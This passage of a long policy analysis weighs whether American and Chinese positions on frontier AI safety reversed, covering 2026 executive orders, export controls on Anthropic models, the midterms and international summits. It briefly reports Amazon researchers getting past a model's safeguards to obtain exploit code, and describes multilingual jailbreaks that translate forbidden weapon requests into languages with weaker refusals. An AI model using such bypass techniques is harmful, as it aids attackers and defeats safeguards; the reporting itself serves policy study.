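The China Media Project names Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark among those who see real convergence. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that China cares about the same safety risks. Singer found a strong similarity between the pledge Chinese companies made in December 2024 and foreign companies' commitments. That doesn't contradict what he later told the New York Times, since the pledge was voluntary and the comparison with California was about legal duties. In China, the nearest equivalents of Western frontier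 policies have come from companies and scientists, while the state's binding rules have mostly dealt with other matters.

Chinese concerns have also widened since. The rules now cover labelling and psychological harm to users, and Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes a sharp rise in official anxiety about unemployment. These harms are real, but the reversal is about others, so figures from Concordia AI are more relevant. A September 2026 column reposted by Jewish World Review cites Concordia's finding that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, as attention moved from what AI systems can say to what they can do. Practice may lag behind research, though. According to Tech Policy Press, a recent evaluation found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuses requests for help with biological weapons less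 reliably than American models do.

The strongest reply to the view that the reversal never happened is that this view is mostly about where each country stands on AI safety, while the reversal is partly a claim about how their positions changed. Just Security's comparison found that American officials had downgraded safety while Chinese officials had slowly begun to say more about it, so that both ended up treating it as a secondary goal. On that reading, the two governments moved in opposite directions, but China never clearly passed the United States. Someone can accept every fact about Chinese censorship and still think that something changed in 2025. The evidence for movement is good, but the evidence that China moved ahead is weak outside speeches and diplomacy, and the EU and California were ahead of it on binding rules for frontier AI.

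### Five questions that separate the views

More Chinese speeches about human control and more Chinese rules on chatbots would be consistent with all three views. More demanding steps would distinguish the views more clearly. A Chinese law requiring companies to test whether their AI could help with biological weapons would be strong evidence against the view that the reversal never happened, and a binding federal safety law in the United States would be strong evidence against the view that it will last.

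The view that the reversal is temporary needs separate predictions for China and the West, because swings in Western opinion and Chinese policy have different causes and need not happen together.

| Question | The reversal will last | It will turn back | It never happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do American elections and laws bring back federal safety rules? | No, because rivalry with China blocks binding rules whichever party is in power | Yes, after a change of power or a serious incident, though later governments may undo them | Either way, federal testing continues under other names, and the EU and the states keep their laws |
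| Do summits return to frontier AI? | Western governments keep it to the margins while China raises it in bodies of its own | It returns as the mood in Western capitals changes | Countries agree on wording but not on shared tests or thresholds |
| Does China make testing for frontier dangers compulsory? | Yes, and it keeps the rules when growth slows | Rules tighten when leaders feel strong and loosen when they feel behind | New rules continue to deal mainly with content, data and users |
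| Who pays for safety institutes and gives them powers? | China's body gains staff and authority while Western institutes lose them | Western budgets recover after incidents, and Chinese support varies with confidence and growth | Western institutes stay well ahead, and China's remains a loose network |
| What does China do as its models near the frontier? | It delays or restricts dangerous models even at a commercial cost | It restricts them if leaders feel secure, and hurries them out if they fear falling behind | It filters political content but releases powerful open-weight models with few other safeguards |

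## Whether American elections and laws restore federal safety rules

The three views of the reversal lead to different predictions for Washington. If the reversal is going to last, there would be no binding federal rules for frontier AI. If it is going to turn back, those rules would return after a change of power or a serious incident. If it never happened, little would really change. In 2026 the United States had both a serious scare over an AI model and an election that the governing party lost badly, so that year tests these predictions better than most.

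### From revocation to early access

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed the order that Trump later revoked. It lasted less than fifteen months. Its main requirement for developers was to report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. Three days after revoking it, Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its stated aims were American leadership and AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

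Trump then acted against state AI laws by signing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 11 December 2025. The order lets the attorney general sue states over AI laws that the attorney general considers unconstitutional, and it ties some federal funding for states to their AI policies, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025). That summer, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove similar funding conditions from Trump's main tax and spending bill.

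The December order also told White House advisers to work with Congress on a single federal framework that would preempt, or override, state AI laws. The White House had delayed an earlier draft after it appeared in the press and many members of Congress, including some Republicans, objected. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the final version limited the legislation the advisers could request. By the end of 2025, federal officials had removed their own rules for frontier developers and were trying to remove the states' rules as well, which fitted the view that the reversal would last.

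Their priorities changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model skilled at hacking. Trump's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary process for such models. Officials run a classified test of how well a model can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days (90 in an earlier draft) before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, nothing in this process authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

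The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists several gaps in this arrangement. A major developer could decline to take part, and 30 days might be too short to find a problem. The order also provides no new money. It directed the Treasury to set up a clearing house for software flaws, but the Treasury's 2027 budget request included no funds specifically for one.

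Officials finished the detailed AI testing framework in early August but did not publish it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. That probably includes the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but might not include Meta's or SpaceX's. American open-weight models are exempt, even though nobody can recall them once they are downloaded. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

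### How export controls took two models offline

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department told one company that it needed a licence.

On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software flaws in response to their prompts, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After officials learned of the findings, they tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

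On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This one required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable or Mythos.

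An export control could apply to users inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a French engineer in California, the law treats the release as an export to France. The letter therefore covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it complied by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans.

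Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item is at unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

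Both grounds were open to challenge. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Lutnick also had to treat access to a model as an export. People who use Fable send a prompt over the internet and get an answer without seeing the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests its supporters think the department doesn't already have it.

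The department's best answer may be distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have done this to its models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this answer would succeed, because the rule on deemed exports already excludes compiled software, even though a determined engineer can take that apart too. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the letter struck down, but the department withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

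On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls, and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

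The danger posed by the bypass is disputed. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code. The company had an interest in that result, but it also reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, thought Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the change. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House hearing in July that no other agency had reviewed the department's action and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

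Some observers doubted that the government had acted because the models were dangerous. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell whether officials feared the model or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Their motive matters for judging whether the reversal will last, because officials who feared the model will probably act against dangerous models again, while officials who wanted to hurt Anthropic may not.

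### Permission without a licensing law

The administration had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI, so that company's next release makes retaliation a less complete explanation. On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

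Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would affect Britain directly, because the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

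Conner, who is in charge of technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that several steps together amount to a licence, though none created one alone: an order inviting companies to submit models, an example of what happened to a company that resisted, and a public approval for one that cooperated. He argues that a voluntary programme is voluntary "in name only" if companies are punished for refusing it. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits. Under the present arrangement, he writes, officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other, without anyone finding out.

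Writers with different politics described the order the same way. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argued in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had really set up involuntary preapproval, and that Fable and GPT-5.6 had confirmed this. In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), an official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases, but two other people said the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models.

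The denial is legally correct, since no statute requires approval. But industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, and companies that believe this will behave much as if they needed a licence. Unlike an ordinary licensing system, the programme has no published criteria, deadlines or right of appeal. The best test of Conner's argument would be for a leading developer to release a covered model without offering early access. If officials did nothing, the programme would look more voluntary than he thinks.

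### Hacking, and not much else

The June order covers only part of what governments meant by safety at Bletchley, because its threshold depends entirely on a model's hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceived its testers, would not count as a covered frontier model unless it was also very good at hacking.

The choice of agencies fits this narrow purpose. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work and need only consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. A presidential memorandum of 5 June does address control. Under it, AI systems that national security agencies adopt should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable",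 but it places no duty on companies that release models to the public.

The Brennan Center (2026) sees the order as an attempt to combine the administration's dislike of regulation with a recognition that some risks are too serious to ignore. This partly supports the view that the reversal never happened, since federal officials were again testing for dangerous abilities while avoiding the word "safety". But that view predicts continuity, and nothing Washington did under Biden or in 2025 resembled forcing a commercial model offline. The view that the American retreat was temporary better explains June 2026, at least for hacking.

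A later president could end this oversight quickly, because it depends on an executive order, which any president can revoke, and on a contested use of export law. Officials could even stop asking for models without the public noticing, because the framework is secret. The companies' own commitments may be more stable. Anthropic has promised the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff to help government testers and computing power for their research. The company also wants such rules written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers, and it has good reason to, since its competitors would then bear the costs it already bears.

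### The November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will take control in January. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites Associated Press counts showing that they flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. They won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), written the morning after the election, gave early projections that Democrats might end up with 56 of the 100 senators and as many as 261 of the 435 representatives.

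AI came up often in the campaign, but frontier risk seldom did. Candidates of both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*.

Political committees that focus on AI also spent $72.3 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Those favouring safety rules or wider limits on the industry spent $44.4 million of it, and those favouring lighter regulation spent $27.9 million. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, supports a single federal law that would preempt state laws. It received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. Hashim reports that the network lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered. Two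 of the groups opposed to the industry campaigned against eleven candidates, all of whom lost.

Whether AI changed many votes is less certain. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' success at least partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters in ten states also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Hashim, however, accepts that AI played some part but thinks it decided few votes outside certain local contests and ballot measures.

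Hashim's reading is more convincing. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, and people who call an issue a major factor may still vote as they would have anyway. All eleven of the group's targets lost, but in a year like this a group that picked vulnerable Republicans would have had a good record whatever it said about AI. The ballot measures are better evidence because people voted on the issue itself. But the measures were about where companies may build data centres, and a voter can oppose a data centre for its size or power use without having any opinion on testing AI models.

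The cause of the victory may not matter much for federal law, because legislators will act on what they believe won or lost them the election. Gardner (2026), in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, separates AI's influence on voters from the results' effect on AI policy, which doesn't depend on whether AI influenced voters. Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, noted that Democrats pointed to AI governance and data centres as continuing priorities in their victory speeches. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's money.

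### What the new Congress could pass

A bill needs 218 votes in a full House and 51 in a full Senate. In practice most bills need 60 senators, because a minority can otherwise filibuster, or prolong debate indefinitely. Congress can override a presidential veto with two thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators when everyone votes.

| Step | Votes needed at full attendance | Republicans needed if Democrats hold 261 and 56 seats |
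|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 29 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

The last column uses Hashim's highest figures and assumes that every Democrat votes for the bill. With 54 senators, Democrats would need six Republicans to end a filibuster and thirteen to override a veto. Winning four to six Republicans is realistic, particularly as some began to criticise Trump after the defeat. It is much harder to imagine 29 representatives and 11 senators voting to override a president of their own party. Senate Democrats could abolish the filibuster, but that would not help them override a veto. Whether the bill becomes law therefore depends almost entirely on Trump's signature.

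Legislators often attach a disputed measure to a bill that the government can't easily do without, such as the annual defence authorisation or the bills that fund federal agencies. This makes the measure harder for a president to reject, because he or she has to accept or reject the bill as a whole. Opponents of state AI laws tried this with the 2025 tax and spending law, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove their measure. The method works best when the measure already has support in both parties.

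The most prominent frontier AI bill has sponsors from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which would preempt some state law. Hashim expects Congress to go further in the first few months of 2027, with a bill that would set tough safety standards, require testing and approval for the most powerful models, and preempt less state law. All pending bills expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

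Other proposals address some of the same issues. The Congressional Research Service mentions a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which deals with transparency and security testing for frontier models, and the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, which would require certain AI systems to be evaluated before use. The Remote Access Security Act would help the Commerce Department repeat what it did in June, but it wouldn't set a standard for deciding which models are dangerous, so its passage might not be much evidence about safety.

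Democrats may also want to restrain the president as much as the companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the executive may need a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, and regards the FRONTIER Act and an AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at the problem. It wants any such power to come with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the decision. Such a law could make it harder for officials to stop a release than it was in June 2026, but could also make that power much more likely to survive.

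OpenAI suggested "reverse federalism," in which Congress would copy the frontier laws of California and New York, and a pending one from Illinois, into federal law and then stop states from making their own (described in Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). It also wanted CAISI to become the government's main body for evaluating frontier models. If the federal law were as strict as the state laws, developers everywhere would face similar duties, and the federal government would have binding safety rules for the first time. If it were weaker, developers' total obligations would fall even though Washington would appear to have returned to safety. Even an equally strict law would carry some risk, because a later Congress could repeal it in one vote, whereas opponents now have to defeat several state laws separately.

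### What Trump and his officials have said

Trump's statements don't show clearly what he would sign. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

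These statements are partly compatible. Trump has become more willing to admit that AI is risky, but he still opposes anything he thinks would make the United States lose its lead. He gave that reason in May for cancelling the first version of the June order. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further after the president's November talks with Xi Jinping, saying that both leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

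The statement of 19 November matters most for the forecast about legislation. Hashim argued that defeat would make Trump more likely to sign a strong bill, because he hates losing and might replace the advisers he blames. Hashim's other reason was that AI companies preparing for a Democratic president in 2028 would soften their opposition. Two weeks after the defeat, Trump still publicly opposed strong regulation. But he was addressing foreign governments, and might accept from Congress what he would reject from an international body, so the statement only slightly weakens Hashim's argument.

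The Super Intelligence Force is modest evidence of a return to federal safety rules too, because a president can create a task force by announcement and let it lapse quietly. Putting an intelligence chief in charge also suggests that the White House still sees AI risk mainly as a security matter. The task force would be stronger evidence if it published standards for loss of control, or if Congress gave it legal duties and a budget.

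### What to watch before 2029

The events below run from the weakest evidence of a lasting American return to safety to the strongest.

| Indicator | When to look | How much it would show |
|---|---|---|
| House or Senate hearings on frontier AI and the secret framework | From January 2027 | Very little, since the new majority will probably hold them under any of the three views |
| The White House publishes the framework | Any time | A little; officials would find it harder to abandon quietly |
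| Officials delay another company's model and give technical reasons | At each major release | Something, especially if the reasons go beyond hacking |
| Congress sets aside money for federal testing of models | By 1 October 2027, when the 2028 budget year starts | More, because it pays for specialists who would resist closure |
| Both chambers pass compulsory testing for frontier models | By mid-2027, or in the defence bill at the end of the year | A good deal about Congress, even if Trump vetoes it |
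| The president signs a statute with testing duties and penalties | Before January 2029 | Strong evidence against the view that the reversal will last |
| A federal agency penalises a developer under that statute | After the duties take effect | The strongest evidence available under this president |

WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas, so it would be more surprising if these didn't happen. Because the majorities are so large and a bill already has a Republican sponsor, Congress's failure to pass anything on frontier AI by the end of 2027 would be good evidence that rivalry with China, or pressure from the industry, blocks federal rules whichever party is in charge. A veto would be weaker evidence, because it would show only that one president was opposed.

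A statute's content matters as much as whether it is signed. A statute that requires tests only for hacking will make the June 2026 policy permanent without restoring the wider concerns raised at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Requiring tests for biological weapons and loss of control would go much further. Observers should also compare any federal duties with the state laws they replace.

On 7 November 2028, Americans will elect a new president, who will take office on 20 January 2029. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI the day he took office in 2025. A statute would be harder to undo, because repealing it would take the same votes in Congress as passing it, but a hostile president could still leave it unenforced or appoint officials who interpret it narrowly. If the next president supports the rules, their survival will be weak evidence that they are durable. Enforcement by the officials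 of a president who had campaigned against the rules would be much better evidence that the federal return to safety will outlast one administration.

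## What the India summit did with safety, and what later meetings can show

A return to safety could also show in the international AI summits, the fourth of which was held in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. If the reversal is lasting, only Chinese officials would press the subject of frontier AI, at the summits or in bodies of their own. If it never happened, the summits would produce general wording without shared tests. If it is temporary, Western governments would return to the subject, but silence in February is only weak evidence against a temporary reversal because Anthropic did not announce Mythos until April.

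The Indian hosts named the meeting the AI Impact Summit and opened it to the public. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), whose authors took part, puts attendance at 300,000 and describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes a shift in the summits' focus from existential risks at Bletchley to AI's practical effects in India.

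### What governments endorsed

India's Ministry of External Affairs has published the full New Delhi Declaration. It has seven pillars, or *chakras*: human capital, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. In most sections, the signatories state an aim, then "take note of" or "recognize" a voluntary project, such as a charter, a playbook or a collection of examples.

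Only the "Secure and Trusted AI" section, two short paragraphs, comes close to the concerns raised at Bletchley. Governments agree there that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They list "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation" as remedies. They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can adapt.

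The declaration does not mention frontier AI, weapons, thresholds or loss of control. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear, while "voluntary" appears ten times and "non-binding" three times. Even if "security" is read as "safety" throughout, the declaration names no danger and proposes no test.

Reports of how many governments endorsed the declaration differ because the counts were made at different times and some include international organisations. On 20 February India's technology minister expected at least 70 signatories, according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026). The declaration came out late the next day, and *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported 88 countries and international organisations. Two of the endorsers are organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural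 Development, so "86 countries" and "88 countries and organisations" probably describe the same list. More governments then joined, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives 91 countries and organisations. The ministry's list has since reached 92, of which 90 are countries.

The list of endorsers includes Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. India invited far more governments than Britain had to Bletchley, and a text that requires nothing in particular is easier to endorse, so the longer list is not evidence of a stronger consensus on safety.

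Britain endorsed the India summit's text a year after refusing to sign the Paris statement, which it had called too thin on global governance and national security. The India text contains hardly more on either subject, which makes it harder to believe that Britain was defending Bletchley's legacy when it refused to sign in Paris.

### What the companies promised in Seoul and New Delhi

AI companies made their own promises at both summits. The Seoul pledges are in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. According to TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*, the companies that signed in New Delhi included the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, as well as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, which had all signed in Seoul.

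| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies examine | Risks from their frontier models, before release and, as appropriate, during training | How people use AI, in anonymised and aggregated form |
| Purpose | Keeping severe risks within set limits | Informing policy on jobs, skills and productivity |
| Limits | Thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | None |
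| If a risk stays above the limit | Not developing or deploying the model at all | No equivalent |
| Testing | Attacks on their own models, by staff and outsiders, to find severe and novel threats | Evaluations in under-represented languages and cultural contexts |
| What they publish | A safety framework by the Paris summit, and how they carry it out | Findings about usage |
| Outside scrutiny | An explanation of how governments and others take part, if at all | No equivalent |

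Nothing in the New Delhi column would require a company to hold back a model, but the promise on languages has some bearing on safety. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, explains that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English. Someone who wants help with a weapon can translate a forbidden request into a language where the model's refusals are weaker, or mix several languages in one prompt. The brief describes a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which government testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The safeguards against deliberate attempts to get round a model's rules were consistently the weakest, especially outside English.

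*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) also welcomed the language commitment as the product of years of research and advocacy. But a company could keep it by checking whether a chatbot gives good farming advice in Telugu. The commitment would apply to frontier AI only if companies chose to run their tests for weapons and hacking in languages like Telugu, as the Forum recommends.

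The contrast with Seoul is also smaller in practice than on paper, because many companies that promised there to publish a safety framework did not do so. Twenty companies signed, four of them later than the rest. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows that twelve had published a framework by late 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Six had published nothing: Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that these three were the only Chinese signatories. So none of the Chinese companies had kept the promise, compared with twelve of the other seventeen.

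Publishing a framework is also only a first step. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria, some adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and many promises were too vague for outsiders to tell whether companies had kept them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the frameworks typically set no numerical risk thresholds and that no standard external audit exists.

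Still, the Seoul pledges gave legislators something to turn into law, and Stelling and colleagues note that legislators have begun to build the frameworks into reporting requirements. The New Delhi pledges are less likely to have this effect, because a promise to publish usage statistics gives legislators much less to work with. The New Delhi commitments did not cancel the earlier ones, but the governments at the summit missed an obvious occasion to ask eight companies where their frameworks were.

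### Washington signed, and Beijing said little

The United States endorsed the declaration a year after refusing to endorse the one in Paris. On 20 February, the day before the text came out, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The endorsement is compatible with the speech, because a government can take note of voluntary projects and still oppose binding international rules. Brookings sees the endorsement as a possible sign that Washington will accept soft cooperation.

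Diplomacy may better explain why the United States endorsed the declaration. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, during the same summit, and refusing to endorse the host's declaration would have been awkward. The New Delhi text has sections on sharing AI's benefits and on its energy use, so the kind of wording that American delegates reportedly disliked in Paris was evidently no longer enough to keep the United States out.

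Most of Kratsios's speech was about selling American technology. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes an offer in which partner countries would own and run systems built on American chips and models, with help from a new Tech Corps inside the Peace Corps. Kratsios did name trust and regulatory certainty as the two limits on AI adoption. His point about trust is a commercial argument for reliable products, and it would apply equally to a model that posed no severe risk.

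China also endorsed the declaration, but its delegation was smaller than in Paris and made fewer announcements. In Paris, Chinese participants had launched CnAISDA with a good deal of publicity. Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the delegation to New Delhi. He repeated China's support for multilateral governance, praised open-source AI and promoted the upcoming World AI Conference in Shanghai, but did not mention WAICO, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed the year before. Perrigo called China "all but absent" from New Delhi, and a participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* said Chinese participation was "almost nonexistent".

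The summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, China's biggest holiday. That accounts well for a small delegation, but not for Chen's omission of WAICO, which an official who had already made the journey could have mentioned in a sentence.

Rivalry with India is another possible explanation. Perrigo describes India as China's strategic adversary, and Chinese officials had little reason to add to the prestige of an Indian summit. But NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* calls the relationship "contentious but warming", and a government determined to snub India would probably not have endorsed the summit's declaration. Chinese officials may also have been saving their news for Shanghai, where, five months later, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up WAICO. This explanation fits Chen's silence best, although it is easier to see in hindsight.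 IAPS cites reporting from before the summit that China meant to observe and learn without dominating the conversation.

All three explanations would hold whether or not Chinese leaders were worried about frontier AI, so we can learn almost nothing about the reversal from the low profile. The delegation's statements are slightly more useful. By these accounts, they focused on cooperation, open source and the needs of developing countries, much as before. The delegation had an audience of more than 100 countries while Washington was rejecting global governance. This was an opportunity for a government trying to lead on AI safety, but the delegation did not use it to talk about loss of control.

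The evidence on Western governments is better, but it comes more from their speeches than from the declaration. India proposed the declaration, and even a government deeply worried about frontier AI might have endorsed it out of courtesy. But Western leaders chose the subjects of their own speeches. Kratsios spoke about exports, while President Macron spoke about technological independence and praised India's decision to build small language models that run on smartphones. Official Western emphasis on frontier AI was therefore still low in February 2026, and neither side took the lead on it in New Delhi.

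Brookings replies that the summit still addressed safety, through practical work on testing and standards. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, presented its findings in New Delhi. Officials and researchers discussed how to test models that are too capable for existing benchmarks, and how to revise the form developers use to report their safety practices under a voluntary G7 code. The United States mentioned a new CAISI project to develop secure standards for AI agents, and CAISI still convened the international network of safety institutes.

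This is a fair description of what specialists were doing, and it supports the view that the reversal never happened. But it is evidence more about experts and agencies than about what governments were willing to endorse. Brookings also cites American guidance on the safe use of AI by federal agencies, but that guidance covers the government's own purchases, not what developers release. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed loss of control and other dangers "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome.

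### The UN dialogue and China's new organisation

Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 60 ministers attended. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting by warning that an experiment was under way on whole societies "without a plan, and without consent", according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*.

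The organisers put safe AI on the programme, but it is not prominent in the outcome. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* carries a summary in which the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise and wider implications, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of them mentions frontier AI or loss of control. The list covers only areas of agreement, so these topics could just as easily be missing because governments disagreed about them as because they were indifferent.

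The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. A real change would be for the co-chairs to list loss of control, or sharing information about serious AI incidents, as an area of agreement. Observers should also find out who proposed the wording. A Chinese proposal that Western governments resisted would suggest that the reversal will last, while an American or British one would suggest that it is temporary.

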